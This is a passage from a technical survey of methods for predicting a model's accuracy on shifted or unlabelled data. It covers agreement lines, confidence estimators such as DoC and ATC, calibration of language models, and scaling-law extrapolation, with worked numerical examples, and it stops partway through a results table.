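These results may not carry over to the way most people use language models now. The largest of the eleven had 7 billion parameters, and all of them were fine-tuned on the task. When the researchers tested checkpoints of another model, OLMo-7B, without fine-tuning, the R-squared was only 0.892 for agreement and 0.909 for accuracy. They conclude that the method is not reliable for models used without fine-tuning.

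Saxena and colleagues also report what happens when someone ignores a failed check. They set a threshold of 0.95 for the R-squared of agreement, and 12 of their image shifts fell below it. ATC had a lower error than ALine-D on 11 of the 12, sometimes by a wide margin. On ImageNet pictures with blur like that of frosted glass, ALine-D had a relative error of 74% and ATC had 16%. On CIFAR-100 images with the same blur, ALine-D had an error of 66% even though the R-squared was 0.93. In this setting, a judge whose check fails would do better to use ATC as the baseline.

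### When models share an error

Two models agree when both are right, but also when they give the same wrong answer, so measuring agreement counts shared mistakes as if they were correct answers. The line can correct for this only to the extent that the models also share mistakes on the ID data.

Spurious correlations are the clearest case. Suppose several models classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds by looking at the background, and each has 95% ID accuracy. In the target data, 30% of the birds appear on the wrong background. The models get about 95% of those birds wrong, so their accuracy falls to 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5%, or 68%. But they still respond to backgrounds in the same way, so every pair of models has equal ID and OOD agreement. The self-check therefore passes, and the agreement line forecasts 95% accuracy, which is 27 points too high.

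Liang and colleagues found that agreement-based forecasts were too high on real datasets with spurious correlations, though models on those datasets rarely share a shortcut so completely. Other changes in the features could also make agreement and accuracy diverge. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a theory in which this happens when the ratio of rare to dominant features changes, and an experiment that changed this ratio by sorting images by how blue they were.

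No method that uses only unlabelled data can rule out errors of this kind. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) stresses that every such method has to make an assumption. Here, the assumption is that the shift does not make models share more of their errors than the line predicts. Using reference models with different architectures or pretraining data makes this assumption more plausible, but does not help if all their training data contains the same shortcut.

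A few labels are a better safeguard. With 100 labelled target pictures, the measured accuracy in the bird example would probably be between 59% and 77%. This estimate is too imprecise to replace the forecast on an ordinary shift, but it clearly rules out 95%.

When models share errors, a forecaster who understands the models may also do much better than the agreement line. Someone who studied the bird classifiers might find that they all rely on the background. They could then count how many birds in the unlabelled target pictures appear in unusual places, and predict most of the fall in accuracy.

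## Reading accuracy off the model's own confidence

Agreement methods need several models, but a forecaster with only one can use its confidence, the probability the model assigns to its own answer. If a classifier gives 70% to "cat", 20% to "dog" and 10% to "fox", it answers "cat" with 70% confidence. Measuring confidence requires no labels, so the forecaster can record it on the target inputs and use it to estimate how many answers are right.

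### Calibration and temperature scaling

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right at every confidence level. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A calibrated model's accuracy therefore equals its average confidence. The two can also be equal when the model isn't calibrated at every level, because overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others.

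Image classifiers are often overconfident even on ID data. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, attribute this to how developers train them. The training loss penalises misplaced confidence, but developers care more about accuracy, so they often keep training after the loss on held-out data has started to rise.

Temperature scaling is the usual correction. A classifier computes a score z for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number τ, the temperature, so the probability of an answer becomes

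exp(z/τ) / (the sum of exp(z/τ) over all answers).

A temperature τ above 1 lowers the model's confidence. With two answers whose scores differ by 3, the model's confidence is 95% at τ = 1 and 82% at τ = 2. The answer with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose τ on labelled held-out ID data, so it corrects overconfidence there but may not do so on the target data.

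### Three estimators

The three estimators below predict accuracy from unlabelled target inputs. DoC and ATC also need labelled ID examples that the model did not train on. Average confidence needs these examples only for temperature scaling.

Average confidence is the mean of the model's confidence over the target inputs, used directly as the forecast.

Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from ID accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

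forecast = ID accuracy − (average ID confidence − average target confidence).

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) takes three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the held-out ID examples and record its confidence on each.
2. Find the threshold for which the share of ID examples with higher confidence equals ID accuracy.
3. Forecast that target accuracy will be the share of target inputs with confidence above that threshold.

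Two formulas in the paper by Garg and colleagues that introduced ATC need correcting before use. The paper presents average confidence as an estimate of error, when it estimates accuracy. Its formula for DoC starts from ID error but gives the change in confidence the wrong sign.

Suppose a classifier gets 8 of 10 held-out examples right, with confidences of .99, .97, .95, .92, .90, .85, .80, .76, .74 and .35. Eight of these are above .75, so .75 is the ATC threshold. On ten target inputs its confidences are .98, .93, .88, .81, .77, .72, .68, .61, .52 and .50.

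| Forecast | Calculation | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | ID accuracy | 80% |
| Average confidence | Mean of the target confidences | 74% |
| DoC | 80% − (82.3% − 74.0%) | 71.7% |
| ATC | 5 of 10 target confidences are above .75 | 50% |

The forecasts differ because they rest on different assumptions. Average confidence is right if the model is neither overconfident nor underconfident overall on the target data. DoC allows for overconfidence but assumes it is the same size on the target data as on the ID data. Here the model is overconfident by 2.3 points on the ID data, so DoC subtracts 2.3 points from its average target confidence. ATC counts how many inputs fall below the threshold, regardless of how far below. Three of the target confidences lie between .60 and .75, which lowers the average only a little but lowers ATC's forecast by 30 points. With so few inputs, each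 one can change ATC's forecast by 10 points, so a real forecast needs hundreds or thousands of inputs.

ATC sets the threshold so that, on the ID data, there are as many wrong answers above it as right answers below it. The forecast is accurate if this is also true on the target data, even though some answers above the threshold are wrong.

Garg and colleagues also tried replacing confidence with negative entropy, the sum of p × ln(p) over all the answers, which also depends on how the model spreads the rest of its probability. A model that gives 60% to one answer and 40% to another scores higher than one that gives 60% to one answer and 10% to each of four others. Using negative entropy usually gave slightly better forecasts.

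### How accurate the estimators are on classifiers

Guillory and colleagues introduced DoC and tested it on 12 kinds of ImageNet model. Their natural shifts included the rebuilt ImageNet, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. ImageNet-A is harder because its makers chose unaltered photographs that an ImageNet classifier got wrong. The figures are MAEs in percentage points.

| Forecast | Natural shifts | Artificial corruptions | ImageNet-A |
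|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 23 | 33 | 87 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 7.6 | 47.6 |
| DoC | 7.2 | – | Similar to average confidence |
| DoC with a fitted line | 5.0 | 3.9 | 38.9 |

The last row is a stronger version of DoC that uses a line to convert the fall in confidence into a fall in accuracy. Guillory and colleagues fitted the line to labelled images with artificial corruptions, then applied it to shifts they had not used for fitting. A forecaster without labels from any shift has to use the plain version.

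A method that predicts accuracy well on artificial corruptions may not do so on natural shifts. Fréchet distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of images are, matched the fitted DoC on corruptions not used for fitting, but did worse than average confidence on the natural shifts. DoC did worse than average confidence on two kinds of blur, and it brought no improvement for a model trained on heavily altered images.

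Garg and colleagues compared the estimators on a wider range of data, mostly with one type of network for images and one for text. The table gives MAEs in percentage points, and its last three columns show results after temperature scaling. ATC is the negative-entropy version except on toxic comments, where there are only two answers, so both versions are equivalent.

| Target data | Average confidence, unscaled | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
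|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet and sketches | 18.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 24.6 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 33.5 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | 7.9 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Toxic comments, by demographic group | 16.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
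| BREEDS, 13 mixed categories, new subgroups | 38.3 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 |
| BREEDS, 30 mixed categories, new subgroups | 44.0 | 26.3 | 25.4 | 10.6 |
| BREEDS, living things, new subgroups | 35.7 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| BREEDS, objects, new subgroups | 41.7 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC has the lowest error in every row. Temperature scaling makes a large difference to average confidence but matters less for ATC. On corrupted ImageNet, it raised ATC's error from 2.6 to 4.9 points. When there are only two possible answers, temperature scaling can't affect ATC, because it leaves the inputs in the same order of confidence and the threshold moves with them.

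ATC is clearly weakest on new subgroups. Its estimates were off by about 7 to 18 points on the BREEDS rows, but by only 4 to 10 points when the researchers applied other shifts to familiar subgroups of the same categories. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) found that networks misclassify breeds and species they have not seen in training with high confidence. This is a likely reason for the larger error, because such mistakes stay above the threshold and ATC counts them as correct.

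Labels from other shifts do not solve this problem. Garg and colleagues fitted a line for DoC on familiar subgroups and applied it to new subgroups of living things. The line reduced DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without any fitting.

### When the threshold gives the right answer

Garg and colleagues proved that no estimator can work for every shift, so they looked for a case in which ATC provably does. Their example has two possible answers and two features. The genuine feature always points to the right answer, though its strength is spread evenly across a fixed range. The spurious feature usually points to the right answer, and the shift changes only how often it does. The classifier adds the two features using fixed weights, and its confidence increases as the total gets further from zero.

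Garg and colleagues proved that, with enough ID data, ATC correctly predicts the accuracy of such a classifier however much the spurious correlation changes. The classifier only has to give the genuine feature some weight in the right direction.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the genuine feature contributes between 0.1 and 1.1 towards the right answer, and the spurious feature contributes 0.5 for or against it.

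1. When the spurious feature points the right way, the total is at least 0.6 and the classifier is always right.
2. When it points the wrong way, the classifier is wrong if the genuine feature contributes less than 0.5, which happens in 40% of these misleading examples. If 10% of ID examples are misleading, ID error is 4%.
3. ATC needs a threshold with 4% of ID examples below it. These are the examples whose total is within 0.2 of zero, where the spurious feature misleads and the genuine one contributes between 0.3 and 0.7. They also make up 40% of the misleading examples.
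4. If half of the target examples are misleading, the error rises to 20%. The share of inputs below the threshold also rises to 20%, so ATC correctly forecasts 80% accuracy.

The forecast is right even though half of the answers below the threshold are correct, because there are just as many wrong answers above it. The shift changes the number of misleading examples but not what they are like, so the two counts stay equal.

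They stop cancelling if the genuine feature also changes. Suppose its contribution now ranges only from 0.1 to 0.6, perhaps because the target photographs are less clear. The classifier is then wrong on 80% of misleading examples, but only 60% of them fall below the threshold. If half of the target examples are misleading, ATC forecasts 70% accuracy instead of the true 60%. Garg and colleagues also found, in a simulation, that narrowing the genuine feature's range made ATC's forecasts too high.

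The amount of ID data matters too, since only the misleading examples help to place the threshold. With 10,000 ID examples, 10% of them misleading, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 7 points with 95% probability. The actual error will often be smaller, but a forecaster with a few hundred ID examples and a very strong spurious correlation has few misleading examples for placing the threshold.

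### Confident mistakes

ATC works in the theorem's example because the two features favour different labels when the spurious one is misleading, which lowers the classifier's confidence. If the classifier gives the genuine feature no weight, it is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ATC can cope with spurious correlations in general.

This happens with the bird classifiers from the previous section, which use only the background. Their accuracy falls from 95% on ID data to 68% on the target data, but they classify a waterbird photographed on land as a landbird with the same confidence as they would a real landbird. DoC forecasts 95% because average confidence does not fall, and ATC forecasts 95% because the same share of inputs stays above the threshold. Average confidence also gives 95% if the classifier is calibrated on ID data. All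 three estimators therefore match the no-change forecast, which is 27 points too high.

Temperature scaling cannot help, because the background reliably predicts the label in the ID data used to choose the temperature. Most real classifiers give some weight to both kinds of feature, so their confidence will usually fall somewhat, though perhaps by less than their accuracy. As with the agreement line, a forecaster who knows about the shortcut can predict accuracy much better.

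### Language models

A classifier assigns a probability to each of its possible answers, but a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Forecasters can get a confidence figure from these token probabilities, from repeated samples, or from asking the model how sure it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these measures are not interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

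#### Token probabilities

Token probabilities work best for multiple-choice questions. If a model gives probabilities of .30, .10, .05 and .05 to the letters A to D, its confidence in A is .30 divided by the total of .50, or 60%. For longer answers, the forecaster can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, but longer answers then tend to score lower. Ten tokens with a probability of .9 each give a product of .35. Taking the tenth root brings the figure back to .9. This makes answers of different lengths comparable, but the result is no longer the probability of the whole answer.

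In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023), Fu, Ye and colleagues tested these estimators on four early language models, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They used labelled data from other tasks to forecast accuracy on one task, a much larger shift than most of those above. ATC was off by 20 to 38 points and average confidence by 5 to 13. They fitted a separate ATC threshold on each of the other tasks and averaged the forecasts, so the result suggests that a threshold fitted on one task works poorly on another.

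Temperature scaling was unreliable in the same experiments. It reduced the error of average confidence from 13.4 to 4.6 points for one model on a set of multiple-choice tasks, but raised it from 5.1 to 14.1 points for another model on MMLU.

Fu and colleagues also trained a small model to predict accuracy from the whole spread of confidences on a task. It beat all the simpler methods in 8 of 12 settings, and on average was about as useful as 40 labelled examples. But in three of the four MMLU settings, the best forecast was the language model's average accuracy on the other subjects. Two of those three models scored about 27%, barely above chance, so their accuracy varied little between subjects. This average takes almost no work to compute, and a judge should include it whenever the target is a new task.

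More recent work still finds calibration problems when the data change. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling only partly removed Mistral-7B's overconfidence on OOD data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a correction that converts token probabilities into estimates of agreement between samples. The corrected estimates were well calibrated on ID data but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities on new kinds of mathematics problem. Training a model to give better confidence estimates helps, but *CALIBER* (2026), which does this, reports that calibration on OOD data remains challenging.

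#### Repeated samples

A forecaster can also ask a model the same question many times, group answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and use the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues did this with 50 samples per question in more than 650 evaluations of models from four families. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size.

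Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. If a base model were right only 60% of the time when 70% of its samples agreed, it could lower its training loss by spreading its probability more widely. Training should remove such errors as long as the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer.

This explanation does not cover most of the models people use. Developers usually train a base model further on human preferences or rewards, which do not penalise misplaced confidence in the same way, and the resulting models were often overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration on mathematics, because a model can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. For example, if 60% of a model's samples give the right answer on every question, taking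 the most common answer gives 100% accuracy, but average confidence predicts 60%.

Repeated samples can also agree on a wrong answer. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "3" to "1 + 1" in 8 of 10 samples, for a confidence of 0.8. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often this happens, using 265,000 samples from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 89% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed with its most common answer on average, but that answer was right only 48% of the time. Average confidence would therefore have been 41 points too high. Part of the agreement came from a spurious cue, the position of the answer options. A smaller check on newer Claude models, up to Claude Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence.

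Ding's published averages allow a rough comparison of the estimators, with GPQA as the ID data and AIME, a mathematics competition, as the target. Ding reports six test conditions, three of which use the same model and style of prompt. Across the six, the no-change forecast and average confidence both have an MAE of 20.8 points, while DoC has an MAE of 10.5. DoC halves the error even though the models are badly overconfident, because it adjusts for their overconfidence on GPQA. But its forecasts are too low in all six conditions. GPQA has four options per question and AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so samples would agree less on AIME even if the models were equally accurate on both. Using the same answer format on both datasets, where possible, would avoid this difference.

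If labelled results from other models are available, consistency can give better forecasts. *Operadic consistency* (2026) used eleven models to fit a line predicting accuracy from a consistency score, then forecast a twelfth model's accuracy on the same dataset, with an average error of 3.0 points. Fitting the line requires labels, although computing the score does not, so this baseline suits a judge better than a forecaster who has only unlabelled inputs.

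#### Stated confidence

Researchers can ask a model how sure it is even when its developer does not reveal token probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, but five models did worse than the guesser.

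For a forecaster, the more useful figure is average stated confidence minus accuracy, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the calibration gap. It equals the error of an average-confidence forecast. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the least calibrated model, was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and exact words from books, but slightly underconfident about facts it had no way of knowing. DoC would apply the correction from one kind of question to the other, where the gap has the opposite sign, and so make the forecast worse.

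*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If the target data are harder than the ID data, overconfidence will probably grow, and DoC will overestimate accuracy.

#### Where confidence carries little information

For some tasks, confidence hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) measures this for programming tasks with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. Confidence reached 0.64 to 0.67 for Qwen3-Coder and only 0.54 to 0.57 for gpt-oss, while methods that use the models' internal states reached 0.69 to 0.83 on in-distribution data.

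The advantage shrank when the programming language changed. For Qwen3-Coder, the score of a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states) fell from 0.76 to 0.67, little better than the 0.64 for confidence. Two methods designed to pick out causally relevant features fell only to 0.73. These scores are for sorting individual answers, and a method that does this well may still forecast overall accuracy poorly. Still, they suggest that on code, a model's internals could give a forecaster information that its confidence does not.

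## Extrapolating from smaller models

Most of the baselines so far need some result from the model itself, such as its ID accuracy or its confidence, but developers often have to forecast how a model will perform before they train it. Scaling-law extrapolation does this by fitting a curve to the results of smaller models and extending it to the larger one. The curve usually relates those results to training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A forecaster who has the smaller models' scores on the target data can fit the curve to them directly, without ID scores.

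### The power law and its floor

The usual curve is a power law, in which multiplying compute by ten always multiplies the error by the same factor. The formula is error = A × C^(−α), where C is compute and the forecaster fits the constants A and α.

Suppose a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP gets 40% of questions wrong, and one trained with 10²² FLOP gets 30% wrong. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the error by 0.75. But some of the error may be impossible to remove, for example because some answers in the test's key are wrong. If this floor is 10%, only the error above it shrinks. That part fell from 30 points to 20, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds.

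| Compute (FLOP) | Error with no floor | Error with a 10% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (measured) | 40% | 40% |
| 10²² (measured) | 30% | 30% |
| 10²³ | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| 10²⁴ | 16.9% | 18.9% |
| 10²⁶ | 9.5% | 14.0% |

Both curves pass through the two measured points, so the data can't show which is right. A third model at 10²³ FLOP would hardly help, because a test of 1,000 questions measures an error rate of 23% only to within about 2.6 percentage points. The forecaster has to assume a floor or estimate it from many models, and the choice of floor matters more the further the curve extends.

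Power laws work best for loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. To compute it, developers take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over all tokens. The best-known formula, the Chinchilla law, is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, explain that loss needs a floor because text is partly unpredictable, however good the model.

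Forecasts of loss can be very accurate. Delphi is a set of language models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. The Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a description of one of these models, reports that the developers registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than that model's training run.

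The form of the curve still matters. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs made from smaller runs. A plain Chinchilla fit had a mean absolute error of 0.149 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), and the Delphi team's own forecast had an error of 0.018. A general-purpose prediction program that corrected the Chinchilla fit using each run's settings reached 0.009. None of these methods uses the models' internals. A judge who used the plain fit as the baseline would therefore accept errors about eight times as large as those of the Delphi team's forecast.

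### From loss to accuracy

Few people care about loss for its own sake, so forecasters often add a second step. They first extrapolate loss from compute, then convert loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to existing models:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Here L is the loss, b is chance accuracy and a is the difference between chance and the highest possible accuracy. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the curve is.

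Suppose chance is 25%, the highest possible accuracy is 95%, L₀ is 2.2 and k is 10. A forecast loss of 2.20 gives an accuracy of 60%. If the loss turns out to be 2.25, accuracy is only 51.4%, so an error of about 2% in the loss makes the accuracy forecast 8.6 points too high. An error of 0.05 matters much less near the top of the curve, where a loss of 1.90 gives 91.7% and a loss of 1.95 gives 89.7%.

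*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this method assumes that average loss contains everything needed to predict accuracy and that the curve has this shape. The first assumption is doubtful. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with almost the same loss differed substantially in task performance.

Krajewski and colleagues skip the intermediate step and fit −ln(accuracy) = A/C^α, which treats the negative logarithm of accuracy as a power law in compute, C. If accuracy is 50% at one budget and 60% at ten times that budget, the formula gives 68.6% and 75.8% after the next two tenfold increases. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that chance performance scores zero.

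Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters. They tested the formula on twelve benchmarks, forecasting results for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest model used to fit it. The direct formula had a mean absolute error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the difference to errors in the first step that grow in the second. The direct formula's error ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

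These are short extrapolations under good conditions. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They found that extrapolation became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by task.

The best-known early success extrapolated further. OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and used it to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval programming problems from about a thousand times less compute. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate. Averaging mattered because results on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

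### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) traces the difficulty to how evaluators calculate multiple-choice accuracy. Evaluators start with the probability that a model gives to the right answer, which changes fairly smoothly with scale. They then compare it with the probabilities of the specific wrong answers offered and record only whether the right answer was the most probable. Each of these two steps weakens the relationship between the score and scale.

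For example, a small model might assign 10% probability to the right answer and 8% to the most tempting wrong one, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model might assign them 20% and 25%. The right answer's probability doubles, but the score on this question falls from 1 to 0 because the wrong answer is now more likely. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers too, and a curve fitted to the right answer's probability doesn't predict them.

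### Tasks that do not scale smoothly

Some tasks show no usable trend at all. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

- inverse scaling, where better models do worse;
- nonmonotonic scaling, where performance changes direction;
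- noisy scaling, where performance improves but the points are widely scattered;
- trendless results;
- breakthroughs, where performance stays flat and then rises suddenly.

Forecasters can predict inverse scaling by fitting a falling curve if the smaller models already show the decline. U-shaped scaling, in which performance falls and then recovers as models grow, is harder to predict. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists it among the patterns that researchers have found in downstream tasks. It could arise on questions with a plausible wrong answer, if small models guess, medium-sized ones learn just enough to favour that answer, and large ones learn enough to reject it. If accuracy goes from 50% to 40% to 30% over three sizes, any simple curve predicts a further fall, even if accuracy actually rises at the next size.

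The trend also depends on which text the forecaster uses to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same trend on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a passage's most sensible ending. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at HellaSwag for the same loss. On another task, changing the text reversed which group looked better. A judge who uses a two-step forecast as a baseline therefore has to choose this text in advance.

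The 39% figure depends on the definition of predictability and the experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if performance was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so an S-shaped curve might still fit some of the breakthroughs. They also found that the pattern could change with the set-up. Results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in another. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Krajewski and colleagues got good forecasts on most of their twelve benchmarks, but they used larger models and excluded results near chance.

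### When the smaller models score near zero

Forecasts extrapolated from smaller models can be far off if those models fail nearly every question. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard S-shaped curve to the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family and used it to forecast the 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME problems. The curve predicted close to 100%, but the model scored 12%, an error of 88 points. Many very different curves pass near two points at zero, and the data gave the fitting program no good basis for choosing among them. Predicting the same score as the smaller models would have been off by only about 12 points.

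Their solution is to make the test easier by known amounts. They show each model part of a worked solution, from none to all of it, so that even weak models get some questions right. They then fit accuracy as an S-shaped function of both scale and the amount of help:

accuracy = max(F, L + (U − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

C is the logarithm of compute or of the number of parameters, H is the amount of help, and σ is the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). L and U are the lower and upper limits of the S, and F is a minimum score, which lets accuracy stay flat before it starts to rise. The forecast is the value for the larger model with H set to zero.

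Across several model families and three hard benchmarks, this reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. For the Qwen2.5 model, it reduced the error from 88 points to 3. In another version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token the weaker model writes. With this version, the forecast from Delphi models trained on at most 10²⁰ FLOP was within 3 points of the 25.9% that the largest model scored on GSM8K with a thousand times as much compute. The standard curve missed by 13 points.

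van Adrichem and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which some models in a family scored zero and others did not, so 21 points overstates the standard curve's usual error. Their method also needs worked solutions to the test questions. But a forecaster who beats a standard curve in such a case has shown very little. A judge should at least include the smaller models' own score as a second baseline.

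### Loss-to-loss lines

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by predicting loss on the target data instead of accuracy. This gives the closest language-model counterpart to accuracy on the line. Mayilvahanan and colleagues plotted models' loss on general text against their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. The points followed a shifted power law:

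test loss = K × (validation loss − E₁)^κ + E₂.

The researchers first estimated E₁ and E₂, the loss floors for the two kinds of data, from curves of loss against compute, and then fitted K and κ. If E₁ is 2, E₂ is 3, K is 1.5 and κ is 1.2, a model with a validation loss of 3.0 has a test loss of 4.5, and one with a validation loss of 2.5 has a test loss of 3.65. Once the floors are subtracted, the relationship between validation loss and test loss is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

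Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time to see what moved the line.

| What they changed | Effect on the line |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Large |
| Tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | Minor |
| Architecture: Llama or Mamba, which process text in very different ways | Slight |
| Model size, context length, learning rate and other optimiser settings | Negligible |

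Two of their Llama models show how much the data matter. Both had 417 million parameters and an average validation loss of 3.58. The one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had an average test loss of 4.04, while the one trained on C4 had 4.78. Most of the difference came from MMLU, where their losses were 2.24 and 5.33. Replacing Llama with Mamba but still training on C4 lowered the average test loss only from 4.78 to 4.75.

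As with CLIP, the reference models therefore need the same pretraining data as the model in question. A developer can use smaller versions or earlier checkpoints of that model.

The line can hold even where accuracy is uninformative. One group of Mamba models never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but their losses followed the line as closely as they did on other tests. The fit was worse for some models with high loss, mostly early in training. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes the finding as a correspondence between loss and capability. This goes further than the evidence, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the right answers, and converting that into accuracy brings back the difficulty that Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

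Forecasters also can't safely assume that the gap between ID and OOD loss stays constant as models grow. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) studies how gaps between test distributions change with compute, using 255 models trained on three datasets. Forecasters who have measured a gap on small models should fit its trend before predicting the gap for a large one.

### Fitting across model families

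Training a series of small models is expensive, and developers rarely publish the compute behind their large ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore fitted curves to about 100 public models from different families. They found that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general capability, but that the relationship between capability and performance on a given task is much the same for all of them. The method has four steps:

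1. Collect many models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the few weighted combinations of those scores that account for most of the differences between models. These combinations serve as measures of general capability.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve from capability to the score on the target task.
4. Calculate the new model's capability from its standard benchmark scores, and read its forecast off the curve.

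If the new model does not exist yet, the forecaster can estimate its capability from compute, using the trend within its model family. Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from smaller models. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler, non-agentic tests.

This is a strong baseline for testing claims to understand a public model. It uses several ID scores instead of one and needs no access to the model's internals. But for a model from a new family, researchers have to run the standard tests first.

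Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested related methods on 38 models by fitting curves to older models and forecasting the best newer ones. They measured root mean square error, which resembles MAE but gives large misses more weight. Predicting scores directly from release date had an error of 12.5 points. Predicting the first principal component from release date, and then the score from that component, reduced the error to 8.2. Replacing the component with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, gave 9.5. An intermediate step therefore helped forecasts from release date, although it hurt in Krajewski and colleagues' experiments. It also hurt when forecasting from compute through Elo, which had an error of 19.7 points, compared with 11.9 for compute alone.

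### How past extrapolations turned out

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast the best scores that agents would reach on three benchmarks by January 2026. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems, Cybench of cybersecurity competition tasks, and RE-Bench of machine learning research problems, where a score of 1 matches human experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people.

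| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Extrapolation | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
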